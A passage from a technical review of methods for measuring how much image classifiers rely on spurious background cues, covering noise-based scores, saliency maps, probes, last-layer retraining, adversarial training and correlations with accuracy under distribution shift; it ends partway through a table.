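loss ratio = (loss from noise on the core − loss from noise elsewhere) / (sum of the two losses)

The transformer DeiT-B loses 4.1 points of accuracy from noise on the core and 1.1 from noise outside it, a loss ratio of 0.57. An ordinary ResNet-50 loses 34.6 and 7.8 points, a ratio of 0.63. Their RCS values are much further apart, at 0.22 and 0.46. Across all 42 classifiers, the median loss ratio calculated from the published accuracies is 0.65 for convolutional networks and 0.56 for transformers, while the median RCS values are 0.43 and 0.21. Convolutional networks score higher on both measures,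 but the gap is much smaller for the loss ratio.

Some models rank very differently on RCS and loss ratio. ViT-T/16, the least accurate of the 42, has the fourth-highest RCS (0.52) but the lowest loss ratio (0.34). The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a lower RCS than the ordinary one (0.31 against 0.46) but a slightly higher loss ratio (0.67 against 0.63). CLIP transformers are near the bottom on both measures, so their low ranking is more dependable.

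The loss ratio can't simply replace RCS, because noise outside the core raised accuracy for four of the convolutional networks, which pushes the ratio above 1. But if two reasonable ways of normalising the same data disagree about a classifier, its RCS is weak evidence about its reliance on spurious features.

### Noise as a shift of its own

The noise test can overstate or understate a classifier's reliance on a region. A classifier may ignore plain sky but respond to speckled sky, because the noise adds a texture that wasn't there before. And since σ = 0.25 leaves water recognisable, a classifier that resists noise could rely on water and lose almost no accuracy. DeiT-B's loss of 1.1 points could mean that it ignores backgrounds or that it still recognises them through the noise.

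Even comparisons between classes are hard to interpret. Without noise, Singla and Feizi's ResNet-50 was 100% accurate on both triumphal arches and ostriches. With very strong noise (σ = 2) on the spurious regions, its accuracy fell to about 40% for arches and almost 0% for ostriches. The model may rely more on the background to recognize ostriches, or the noise may disrupt the network more in those images.

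Removing the background is a more direct test. On RIVAL10 images with grey backgrounds, adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, consistent with their low RFS, while transformers did well. When the researchers trained new final layers on these images, only transformers kept their accuracy. This supports the view that transformers retain much information about the object, whatever the cause of their rising RFS.

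Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, replaced backgrounds with those of other classes and measured how much accuracy 326 ImageNet models lost. On their scale, where 1 is best, transformers averaged 0.93 and convolutional networks of similar size 0.92. CLIP-like models and ordinary networks with the same architecture both averaged 0.93. Transformers and CLIP models thus don't show the large deficits under background replacement that they show under noise. The two studies tested different models, and Hesse and colleagues left out older convolutional networks, but the disagreement suggests part of the RCS difference is specific to noise.

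Cutting an object out of an image can leave its shape visible. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), which tests systems that identify individual jaguars by their coats, notes that blanking the animal leaves a hole that still reveals its pose and the framing of the picture, so the researchers fill the hole with generated background. Noise inside a hand-drawn outline could similarly leave a bird-shaped patch of static and make a classifier that recognises shapes look less dependent on the object than it is.

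### Mask area and small objects

When every pixel gets equally strong noise, a larger region gets more noise in total. An object 56 pixels wide and high covers 1/16 of a 224 × 224 image. The background has 15 times as many pixels, so its total noise (the square root of the summed squared changes) is √15 ≈ 3.9 times as large. Any classifier could therefore seem to rely on the background just because the object is small.

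*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* repeated the test with equal total noise in both regions and found nearly identical trends. Singla and Feizi got the same result from a similar check on single features. Equalising the total has the opposite bias, because it makes the noise on each pixel of a small object 3.9 times stronger than on the background. The agreement between the two versions is therefore reassuring.

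Object size also changes how much a classifier relies on the background. *Corner Cases* cut objects out of ImageNet validation pictures, filled in the holes, and pasted the objects back at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on either their original background or a different one. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, which scores 85.9% on the original pictures.

| Object width | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
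|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 79.8% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| 84 pixels | 74.4% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 56 pixels | 59.6% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

Changing the background of a centred object costs 12 points at the largest size and 39 at the smallest. Position matters less than size.

Objects in ImageNet fill about half the picture on average, so a noise score computed on ImageNet mostly measures reliance on spurious features when the object is large. If the new images show small or distant objects, as camera-trap photographs often do, the score will probably understate how much accuracy the classifier loses.

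The same study tested whether classes with small, off-centre objects have stronger background cues. It gave ConvNeXt-Base the images with the object removed and filled in, and measured how often the network still predicted the object's class. Accuracy was higher for classes with smaller and less centred objects, but the correlation was weak. Object size therefore explains only part of the difference in reliance between classes.

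### Training with noise outside the core

Singla and colleagues also use the masks for training, in a method called *Core Risk Minimization*. It minimises the average loss on images with noise added outside the core region, so the network learns to predict the class when the surroundings are unreliable. Networks trained with noise in every batch overfitted to it and lost clean accuracy, so they left it out of a random half of the batches. They combined this with *saliency regularisation*, which penalises the network when small changes to pixels outside the core would change its loss.

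They trained ResNet-50s four times with each method.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Saliency regularisation | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

The combination raised core accuracy by 11.8 points. Noise alone raised it by 7.2 points, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, so its effect is uncertain. Spurious accuracy fell under the combination, which suggests that the networks didn't just become more resistant to noise everywhere. But training and testing used Gaussian noise outside masks from the same surrogate, and a network can learn to ignore noise outside the object without learning to ignore a background such as water. Singla and colleagues did not measure accuracy on shifted data in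 this experiment.

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18s on chest X-rays in which the disease was correlated with a spurious cue, then reversed the correlation in the test set. In the enlarged-heart task, 90% of the sick patients in training came from one of two X-ray collections. In the pneumonia task, 90% were X-rayed from one of two camera views. One of their methods shuffled the pixels outside the relevant region during training, which destroys the image there much as strong noise would.

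Shuffling raised the AUC on the reversed test set from 0.70 to 0.77 for enlarged hearts and from 0.20 to 0.56 for pneumonia. (The 0.20 is below chance because the ordinary network relies on a cue whose correlation with the label is reversed in this test set.) When the training data had no such correlation, shuffling lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.90 for hearts and from 0.76 to 0.50 for pneumonia. So corrupting the surroundings can help when a shift breaks the correlation, but it can hurt performance when the correlation was absent from the training data.

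Newer methods replace the surroundings with more natural ones. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) detects the object, fills in the rest of the picture, and pastes the object onto a randomly chosen background. The network trains on the same object with many different background cues and no artificial noise. This training doesn't resemble the noise test, so RCS would be a fairer check on this method than on Core Risk Minimization.

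### Saliency maps as an alternative

A *saliency map* shows which pixels most affect a network's prediction. The share of the map that falls on the object would be a natural reliance score and would require no noise. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* computed such maps with Grad-CAM, a common method, and kept the pixels with saliency above 0.5. It then compared them with the objects' outlines using *intersection over union*, the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

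The overlap was similar across models, even though their RFS differed widely. Four other measures of alignment did not separate the models consistently either. Adversarially trained ResNets, for example, had high alignment and the lowest RFS. The maps were more useful for finding individual failures, such as a network recognising ships by the water and birds by twigs.

An object's size also affects saliency scores. *ForAug* (2025) corrects for this by dividing the object's share of the saliency by its share of the picture's area. Evenly spread saliency gives a score of 1, and an object that fills a quarter of the picture but receives half the saliency gets a score of 2. The score still depends on the saliency method. The transformer Swin scored below 1 with Grad-CAM, and the researchers suspect this is because of how Grad-CAM works on that network.

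Viviano and colleagues tested directly whether better alignment goes with better accuracy under shift. They compared networks trained in several ways, with ten random starts each, and measured the overlap between each network's saliency maps and masks of the relevant region. ActDiff trains a network to respond similarly to an image and to a copy with the area outside the mask shuffled. GradMask penalises saliency outside the mask. The table gives AUC and overlap on the reversed test sets.

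| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

For hearts, shuffling gave the highest AUC but improved overlap little. For pneumonia, ActDiff gave the highest AUC and the lowest overlap. Overlap and AUC rose together on a simple artificial dataset, where the task was to count crosses and the cue was a box in a corner. Viviano and colleagues caution against concluding that the relationship never holds, because the X-ray datasets had only a few thousand images each and their shifts were extreme. The link is weak partly because a spurious cue can lie inside the mask, for example in the texture or contrast of the lungs, where measuring overlap would not detect it.

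Some evidence supports alignment. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a classifier together with a component that learns which regions matter for the task, and pushes the classifier's saliency towards those regions. The method outperformed others on most tests with unseen photograph collections. Trained on one collection, LabelMe, its classifier reached 96.6% accuracy on another, Caltech101, against 91.9% for the best competing method. But this shows only that one way of training for alignment also improved accuracy under shift. Viviano and colleagues' GradMask networks also had higher overlap and a higher AUC than ordinary ones, yet overlap poorly predicted which of their networks would do best.

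## Reading reliance from the classifier's own weights

Noise tests and saliency maps estimate reliance from how a classifier's output changes when the image changes. The final layer's weights are more direct evidence. If an auditor knew which activations carry a spurious cue, the weights on those activations would show how much each class's score depends on the cue.

### A detectable feature may have no effect on the output

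Researchers train small classifiers, called *probes*, to detect a feature in a network's activations. If a probe is accurate, the feature is *decodable*, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three whole numbers, i, j and k, as input. Its hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe can recover k perfectly from the third hidden unit, but changing that unit has no effect on the output because its output weight is 0.

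The mismatch also occurs in trained networks, in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects, using probes and *patching*, which replaces some of a network's activations on one image with its activations on another. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little of the count.

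Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, used GroupDRO to train a network to recognise blond hair on CelebA, with gender as the spurious cue. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, but it fell to 40.7% when they froze every layer but the last and trained a new final layer on the ordinary, imbalanced data. A probe predicted gender from the frozen activations with 92.5% accuracy. Both classifiers share those activations, so the probe's accuracy can't explain the 46-point difference between them.

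A stricter test is to delete the property from the activations and check whether the predictions change. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes such experiments, with mixed results. One study concluded that probes can identify features the network uses, and another concluded that they don't always.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds that could recognise birds on plain grey even when they failed on minority groups. The researchers also used pictures with a simple digit on top as the cue and a harder image below as the core feature. When the cue matched the class in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a linear classifier trained on the same network's activations, with balanced groups, still identified the lower image with high accuracy when it was a digit or a piece of clothing. With the same perfect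 correlation, decoding was less successful when the lower image was a photograph of a car or truck.

Their fix, *deep feature reweighting*, discards the final layer and trains a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, averaged over fits to ten random balanced subsets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. In-distribution accuracy fell by about 4 points on both.

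Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to compare features learned in different ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with GroupDRO. After last-layer retraining, it was 91.1% and 90%, respectively, so GroupDRO's advantage came mostly from better weights in the last layer. They also found that worst-group accuracy after retraining rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy. In-distribution accuracy is thus a good guide to the quality of a network's features, and a reliance score would have to add information about how the last layer weights them.

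Some researchers had reported gains from retraining even on held-out data as imbalanced as the training set, which suggested that retraining itself reduces reliance. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that the gains came from *neural collapse*, in which the activations for all training images of a class shrink towards a single point, but saw no strong evidence of it within normal training times on four benchmarks. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images between 0.05 and 1, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data.

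The earlier gains came from balancing the data in ways that were not obvious. One method retrained on the balanced Waterbirds validation set, and another gave extra weight to images the original network did poorly on. How much the last layer relies on the cue therefore depends largely on the balance of the data used to fit it.

### Worst-group accuracy from two weights

A model with two features shows how the weights determine worst-group accuracy. The label is +1 or −1, and the core feature is the label plus noise. The cue is a value of +1 or −1, which usually matches the label, plus noise. The two noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. A linear classifier gives the core feature weight 1 and the cue weight w, and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. Real classifiers can also combine features almost additively. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's class scores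 on Waterbirds were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

Suppose the label is +1. If the cue agrees with it, the total has a mean of 1 + w, and if the cue disagrees, the mean is 1 − w. In both cases the variance is 1 + w², because multiplying a feature by w multiplies its variance by w². The classifier is correct when the total is positive, so

accuracy when the cue agrees = Φ((1 + w) / √(1 + w²))
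accuracy when the cue disagrees = Φ((1 − w) / √(1 + w²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. By symmetry, the results are the same for the label −1. The table assumes that the cue agrees with the label in 95% of in-distribution images.

| Weight w on the cue | Accuracy, cue agrees | Accuracy, cue disagrees (worst group) | In-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
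| 0.25 | 88.7% | 76.7% | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% | 89.8% |
| 0.75 | 91.9% | 57.9% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 32.7% | 88.1% |

The classifier with w = 0.5 has higher in-distribution accuracy than the one with w = 0 but much lower worst-group accuracy. Ranking the two by weight, rather than by in-distribution accuracy, gives the correct order for worst-group accuracy. The classifiers with weights of 0.25 and 2 have the same in-distribution accuracy, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 44 points.

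In-distribution accuracy peaks when w is close to 0.75, so training for average accuracy leads to heavy reliance on the cue. If the cue agreed with the label only half the time, the peak would be at w = 0, which is consistent with the effect Hill and colleagues observed with balanced data.

The weight ranks classifiers correctly only if they have equally good features. Suppose another classifier ignores the cue, but its core feature is weaker, with a mean of ±0.3 instead of ±1. Its worst-group accuracy is Φ(0.3) = 61.8%, lower than the 67.3% of the classifier with w = 0.5. A forecast across different networks therefore needs a measure of feature quality as well as reliance.

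### Spurious weight share and the SCER theorem

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, use a similar measure for a regression model with separate core and spurious features. The output depends only on the core features, but the spurious ones are correlated with them. Their measure is

spurious weight share = sum of squared weights on spurious features / sum of all squared weights

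In the two-feature model this equals w²/(1 + w²), which is 20% for w = 0.5 and 80% for w = 2. They compared a regression restricted to core features with one that could use every feature, then randomly changed how the spurious features relate to the core ones. The unrestricted model had lower in-distribution loss in some settings and higher loss in others, but the change always harmed it more. (Both models had adversarial training, which can itself raise the spurious weight share.)

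The share depends on the scale of each feature. If the cue's values were ten times as large, a weight of 0.05 would produce the same predictions as a weight of 0.5 did before, but the share would drop from 20% to 0.25%. This matters in practice because training usually favours small weights, and a large-scale feature needs only a small weight to affect predictions. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual penalty on a direction in activation space is inversely proportional to the variance along it. A classifier can therefore rely heavily on a high-variance cue while giving it a small weight.

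Their remedy is *whitening*, which transforms the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. It needs no group labels. In a simulation with a cue at five times its original scale and many irrelevant features, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer irrelevant features than training examples.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* proposes a training method called SCER and proves a theorem that avoids the problem of scale. The theorem uses two directions in activation space. The core direction, Δcore, is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes on the same background. The spurious direction, Δspur, is the difference between the mean activations on the two backgrounds for the same class. The proof assumes that the activations in every group follow a Gaussian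 distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, and that the training data contain almost no minority images. For a classifier with weights β,

worst-group error = Φ(½ × (β·Δspur − β·Δcore) / √(βᵀΣβ))

whenever a minority group is the worst group, as it usually is. The product β·Δspur is the average change in the classifier's score when only the background changes. Rescaling a feature and adjusting its weight to match leaves this product unchanged.

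The two-feature model is a special case with Δcore = (2, 0), Δspur = (0, 2), uncorrelated noise and β = (1, w). The worst-group error is then Φ((w − 1)/√(1 + w²)), which is 1 minus the worst-group accuracy derived above. The paper also shows that, under its assumptions, ordinary training leads to weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(Δcore + Δspur). In the two-feature model, these weights give w = 1 and a worst-group accuracy of 50%.

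The paper's experiments give some evidence that the theorem's terms matter in real networks. Worst-group accuracy was lower when the spurious term was larger and higher when the core term was larger. On coloured digits with a 95% correlation between colour and label, adding both terms to the training objective raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%. The gain is small partly because the comparison method, GroupDRO, already used group labels in training.

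### Prediction depth as an early warning

Another approach looks for the cue in a network's early layers. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) use *prediction depth*, which measures how many layers a network needs to classify an image. At each layer, they compare the image's activations with those of a sample of training images and predict the label of its nearest neighbours. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this prediction stops changing. Images that the network can classify from a simple cue have a low prediction depth.

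To test whether easy cues do more harm, they trained a ResNet-18 on two-part pictures in which the cue always matched the label. In both experiments in the table, the core feature is clothing, which has a mean depth of 3.9 when a network learns it alone. Core-only accuracy is accuracy with the cue blanked out.

| Cue | Mean depth of the cue | In-distribution accuracy | Core-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
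| Photographs of aeroplanes and cars | 6.8 | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.2 | 99.95% | 50.8% |

In-distribution accuracy was nearly perfect in both cases, but the network ignored the harder cue and depended on the easier one.

Low prediction depth can appear early in training. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, where many patients have a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. After one pass through the data, many images already had a low prediction depth, and heatmaps for the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant marks. The finished network had an AUC of 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.74 on those without one, both compared with the same healthy patients.

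Prediction depth needs no group labels, but it measures how easy an image is to classify, and core features can also make an image easy. Murali and colleagues treat a cluster of low depths as suspicious because the task is hard even for radiologists, and then inspect heatmaps to find the cause. The nearest-neighbour comparison is also a kind of probe, so it shows which information a layer contains but not whether later layers use it. Prediction depth works better as a warning to investigate a network than for forecasting its accuracy.

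### Entangled features and missing group labels

Calculating a weight share requires knowing which units carry the cue, but in real networks a single unit often carries both core and spurious information. This mixing can distort the score. In the two-feature model, suppose one unit holds the sum of the core feature and the cue, and the other holds their difference, both divided by √2. These units carry the same information as the original features, so a classifier can make the same predictions from them. A classifier that ignores the cue now gives the two units equal weight, so its spurious weight share is 50% whichever unit an auditor labels spurious. For the classifier with w = 0.5, the share is 90% if the auditor labels the sum unit spurious and 10% if the auditor labels the difference unit spurious. With the second labeling, the classifier that relies on the cue scores better than the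 one that ignores it.

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem on Waterbirds in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*. They used outlines of the birds to measure how much each unit of a ResNet-50 responded to the bird and how much to the background. A linear classifier trained on all 2,048 units had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. Keeping only the 100 units most focused on the bird raised it to 67.7%, still well below the 82.9% of a classifier trained on images with balanced backgrounds. In DINOv2, another network, removing the background-focused units lowered worst-group accuracy, probably because no unit was purely core or spurious.

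A linear transformation that splits the activations into a bird part, a background part and a remainder gave better results. A classifier trained on the 20 main directions of the bird part reached 81.7%. But finding this transformation required a background label for every training image.

Simpler ways of finding the spurious direction can mix it with the core one. For example, an auditor might subtract the mean activations of all images with a land background from those of all images with a water background. In the two-feature model with 95% agreement, the core feature averages 0.9 on images where the cue is +1 and −0.9 where it is −1. The difference is therefore (1.8, 2), while the true spurious direction is (0, 2). Because 45% of the difference's squared length lies along the core feature, a classifier that ignores the cue would seem to rely on it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for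 Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that a probe for a concept can likewise use correlated features from the main task, even when the activations contain features that predict the concept perfectly.

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) fine-tunes a copy of the network to predict the spurious feature as a class of its own, which removes the need to look for the direction by hand. It uses the copy to find the connection that carries the correlation, then suppresses the correlation by changing a single weight in the original network. Someone still has to know what the spurious feature is and collect examples of it.

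The SCER theorem avoids the confusion by comparing backgrounds within each class, but this requires images labeled with both class and background, and the same images can be used to measure worst-group accuracy directly. The theorem therefore helps mainly when the minority group is small, because it uses how far each image's score lies from the decision boundary, not only whether the answer is right. Suppose true worst-group accuracy is 67.3% and there are 56 held-out images from the worst group. Counting correct answers gives a standard error of 6.3 points. The theorem's estimate has a standard error of about 4.8 points if its Gaussian assumption holds and the spread of the scores is estimated from the larger groups. Matching that by counting would take about 70% more images from the worst group.

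## How reliance scores compare with accuracy on shifted data

Few studies have both computed reliance scores and tested the same classifiers on shifted data, which is necessary to find out whether the scores forecast accuracy. In those that have, classifiers that rely more on backgrounds are usually less accurate when backgrounds change. Under other shifts, this relation can weaken or reverse.

### Twenty adversarially trained networks

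Adversarial training is convenient to study because a developer can strengthen it step by step and record how reliance and shifted accuracy change. Moayeri and colleagues had linked adversarial training to heavier weights on spurious features in a regression model, and they tested whether the same happens in image networks. They compared 20 publicly available, adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s, with ordinary networks of the same architectures.

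The networks differ in the attacks they were trained against. An *ℓ2* attack limits the total change to an image. Singla and Feizi's surrogate was trained against this type. An *ℓ∞* ("L-infinity") attack limits the change to each colour value, so it can alter every pixel by the full amount. Each type came in five strengths. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of the ResNet-50s.

| ℓ2 strength | Accuracy | ℓ∞ strength | Accuracy |
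|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | None | 75.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.1% | 0.5/255 | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 1/255 | 72.1% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 2/255 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 4/255 | 63.9% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 8/255 | 54.5% |

Training against stronger attacks lowers in-distribution accuracy, by up to 21 points here, but the two networks in each row differ by less than 2 points. If one network in a row does much worse than the other under a shift, in-distribution accuracy could not have forecast the difference, but a reliance score might have.

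Moayeri and colleagues computed relative core sensitivity (RCS) on ImageNet and relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) on RIVAL10. As the attacks got stronger, both scores fell for the ℓ2 networks, but only RFS fell for the ℓ∞ networks.

Moayeri and colleagues then measured how much accuracy the networks lose when backgrounds change. ImageNet-9 contains ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, with each object cut out and pasted onto another background. The new background comes from a picture of the same class in one version and of a random class in the other. The *background gap* is accuracy on the first version minus accuracy on the second. Both versions contain the same kind of pasting errors, so the effects of these errors roughly cancel. On Waterbirds, the team froze each network, trained a new final layer on the usual imbalanced training set, and compared accuracy on the majority and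 minority groups.

| | ℓ2 networks | ℓ∞ networks |
|---|---|---|
| Larger ImageNet-9 background gap than the ordinary network | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Larger Waterbirds gap than the ordinary network | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If adversarial training made no difference, about half of the networks would have a larger gap than the ordinary network. The counts are therefore strong evidence of an effect for ℓ2 attacks but weak evidence for ℓ∞ attacks. The effect can also be large. The ResNet-50 trained against the strongest ℓ2 attack lost 18.9% of its ImageNet-9 accuracy when random backgrounds replaced same-class ones, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

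The comparison of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks is the study's best evidence that RCS adds information beyond in-distribution accuracy. The two types have similar accuracy, but only the ℓ2 networks have lower RCS, and they also have consistently larger background gaps. RFS fell for both types, so it separates them less clearly. However, this comparison is between two families of networks, and Moayeri and colleagues give no correlation between either score and shifted accuracy, so their results don't show how well RCS would rank individual networks.

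The pattern largely held for other architectures. Among wide ResNet-50s, which have twice as many channels in some layers, the network trained against the strongest ℓ2 attack had a background gap 50% larger than the ordinarily trained network. Some ℓ∞ networks had smaller gaps than the ordinarily trained network. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. They also tested one ℓ2 network for each of five other architectures and found similar results.

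### ObjectNet and the problem with ratios

Pasted backgrounds are artificial, so Moayeri and colleagues also used two shifted datasets that don't involve pasting. ObjectNet, which shares 113 classes with ImageNet, contains photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet test images with added noise, blur and digital distortions. These changes degrade both the object and the background, so they leave the spurious correlations in place.

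One study divided each network's accuracy on the shifted data by its ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was roughly the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet it was lower for the adversarially trained ones. The study concludes that adversarial training harms accuracy under shift specifically when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

The result covers both types of attack, including a case that RCS failed to predict. The ℓ∞ networks did worse on ObjectNet than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest, even though their RCS had not dropped.

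But a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean lower effective robustness. The ImageNet-V2 line fitted by Baek and colleagues predicts 63.8% shifted accuracy for a network with 75.8% ImageNet accuracy and 43.5% for one with 56.1%. Two networks that match these predictions both have an effective robustness of zero, yet the ratio drops from 0.84 to 0.78. It would drop further on a harder shift such as ObjectNet. Some of the decline that Moayeri and colleagues observed could therefore be the normal result of lower ImageNet accuracy.

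The steady ratio on ImageNet-C doesn't fully resolve this. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small pixel changes, so it may keep the ratio up by helping with noise and blur. The contrast between the two datasets would then come partly from a gain on ImageNet-C.

ObjectNet also changes more than the background. Moayeri and colleagues count rotation and viewpoint as spurious features, but a chair seen from below shows different parts, so the core features change too. The results on ImageNet-9 are easier to interpret because only the background differs between its two versions.

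### Why the type of attack matters

The difference between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks has a simple explanation in a linear model. An attacker who can change the features by a limited amount lowers the score by

attack strength × size of the weights

where the size of the weights depends on the type of attack. For an ℓ2 attack it is the square root of the summed squared weights, and for an ℓ∞ attack it is the sum of their absolute values.

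Suppose four features are equally useful and one of them is core. A classifier that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature alone has weights of size 1 by both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ measures. A classifier that puts a weight of 0.25 on each of the four has weights of size √(4 × 0.0625) = 0.5 by the ℓ2 measure but still 4 × 0.25 = 1 by the ℓ∞ measure. Spreading weight onto the spurious features halves the damage from an ℓ2 attack but doesn't reduce the damage from an ℓ∞ attack. Training against ℓ2 attacks therefore encourages reliance on spurious features even if they are somewhat less useful than the core feature.

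An ℓ∞ attack has the same effect only if the spurious features have a larger scale, since the classifier can then use them with small weights. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that this explains why RFS and RCS disagree about the ℓ∞ networks. RIVAL10 has ten classes with very different backgrounds, so an attacker would have to change a background a lot to make it match the wrong class, whereas a small change is enough with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers did not measure the scales, so this remains a conjecture.

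Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) report in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that training against ℓ∞ attacks can even reduce reliance on a spurious feature. They analysed a linear classifier with one core feature and one spurious feature. Each feature's values form two clusters, and the feature is easier to learn when the clusters are further apart relative to their spread. To simplify the mathematics, they trained one classifier on clean data, used it to construct attacked data, and trained a second classifier on the attacked data. They then compared the two classifiers' accuracy on clean test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the class.

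The ℓ∞ attacks raised this accuracy when the correlation between the spurious feature and the class was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to learn. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to learn, both types of attack lowered accuracy.

A small calculation suggests that an ℓ∞ attack can lower or raise the relative weight a classifier gives a spurious feature, depending on whether that feature's signal is weaker or stronger than the core feature's. Suppose the core feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The spurious feature has values around +1 and −1 and matches the class in 70% of images, so its class averages are ±(0.7 − 0.3) = ±0.4. An attack of strength 0.1 moves every feature by 0.1 towards the wrong class. The core average falls to 0.9 and the spurious average to 0.3, so the ratio of spurious to core signal falls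 from 0.40 to 0.33. A linear discriminant, a standard classifier computed from class averages and variances, then reduces the relative weight of the spurious feature in the same proportion. If the spurious values instead lie around ±3 and match the class in 95% of images, the spurious average is 2.7, and the attack raises the ratio from 2.70 to 2.6/0.9 = 2.89.

Wang, Pan and Wang confirmed their analysis on artificial two-feature data, including with ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the classifier at every step. They did not test photographs, because it's hard to measure how easily a network can learn each feature in a photograph. If ImageNet's spurious cues are only moderately correlated with its classes, their analysis could explain why the ℓ∞ networks have no drop in RCS, but nobody has tested this directly.

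### Correlations across 326 models

Hesse and colleagues, who tested 326 ImageNet models on swapped backgrounds, also provide the widest comparison of reliance scores with accuracy on shifted data. They computed nine measures for each model and published the Spearman correlation between every pair of measures. Spearman correlations compare the models' ranks, so they don't depend on the scale of each measure.

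Their target is *relative shifted accuracy*, a model's accuracy on shifted data divided by its ImageNet accuracy. They compute it on five datasets (renditions such as paintings and toys, sketches, stylised photographs, edge drawings and silhouettes) and take the geometric mean. Their background measure, *object focus*, is 1 minus the background gap on ImageNet-9, the same gap that Moayeri and colleagues used.

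Three other measures are useful for comparison. *Class balance* measures how evenly a model performs across ImageNet's classes. It combines 1 minus the standard deviation of the class accuracies with 1 minus the standard deviation of the classes' average confidences. *Corruption robustness* is accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by ImageNet accuracy. *Shape bias* is measured on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. It is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

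Object focus has a correlation of 0.47 with relative shifted accuracy, and accuracy has 0.35. But object focus and accuracy are themselves correlated at 0.72, so object focus may partly stand in for accuracy. The *partial correlation* removes this overlap. For a score s, a target t and a third measure a, it is

(r(s,t) − r(s,a) × r(t,a)) / √((1 − r(s,a)²) × (1 − r(t,a)²))

The partial correlation is (0.47 − 0.72 × 0.35) / √((1 − 0.72²)(1 − 0.35²)) = 0.218/0.650 = 0.34 for object focus with accuracy held fixed, but only 0.02 for accuracy with object focus held fixed. Object focus therefore adds information beyond accuracy, while accuracy adds almost none beyond object focus. The table repeats this calculation for the other measures, using the published correlations.

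| Measure | Correlation with relative shifted accuracy | With accuracy fixed | With class balance fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
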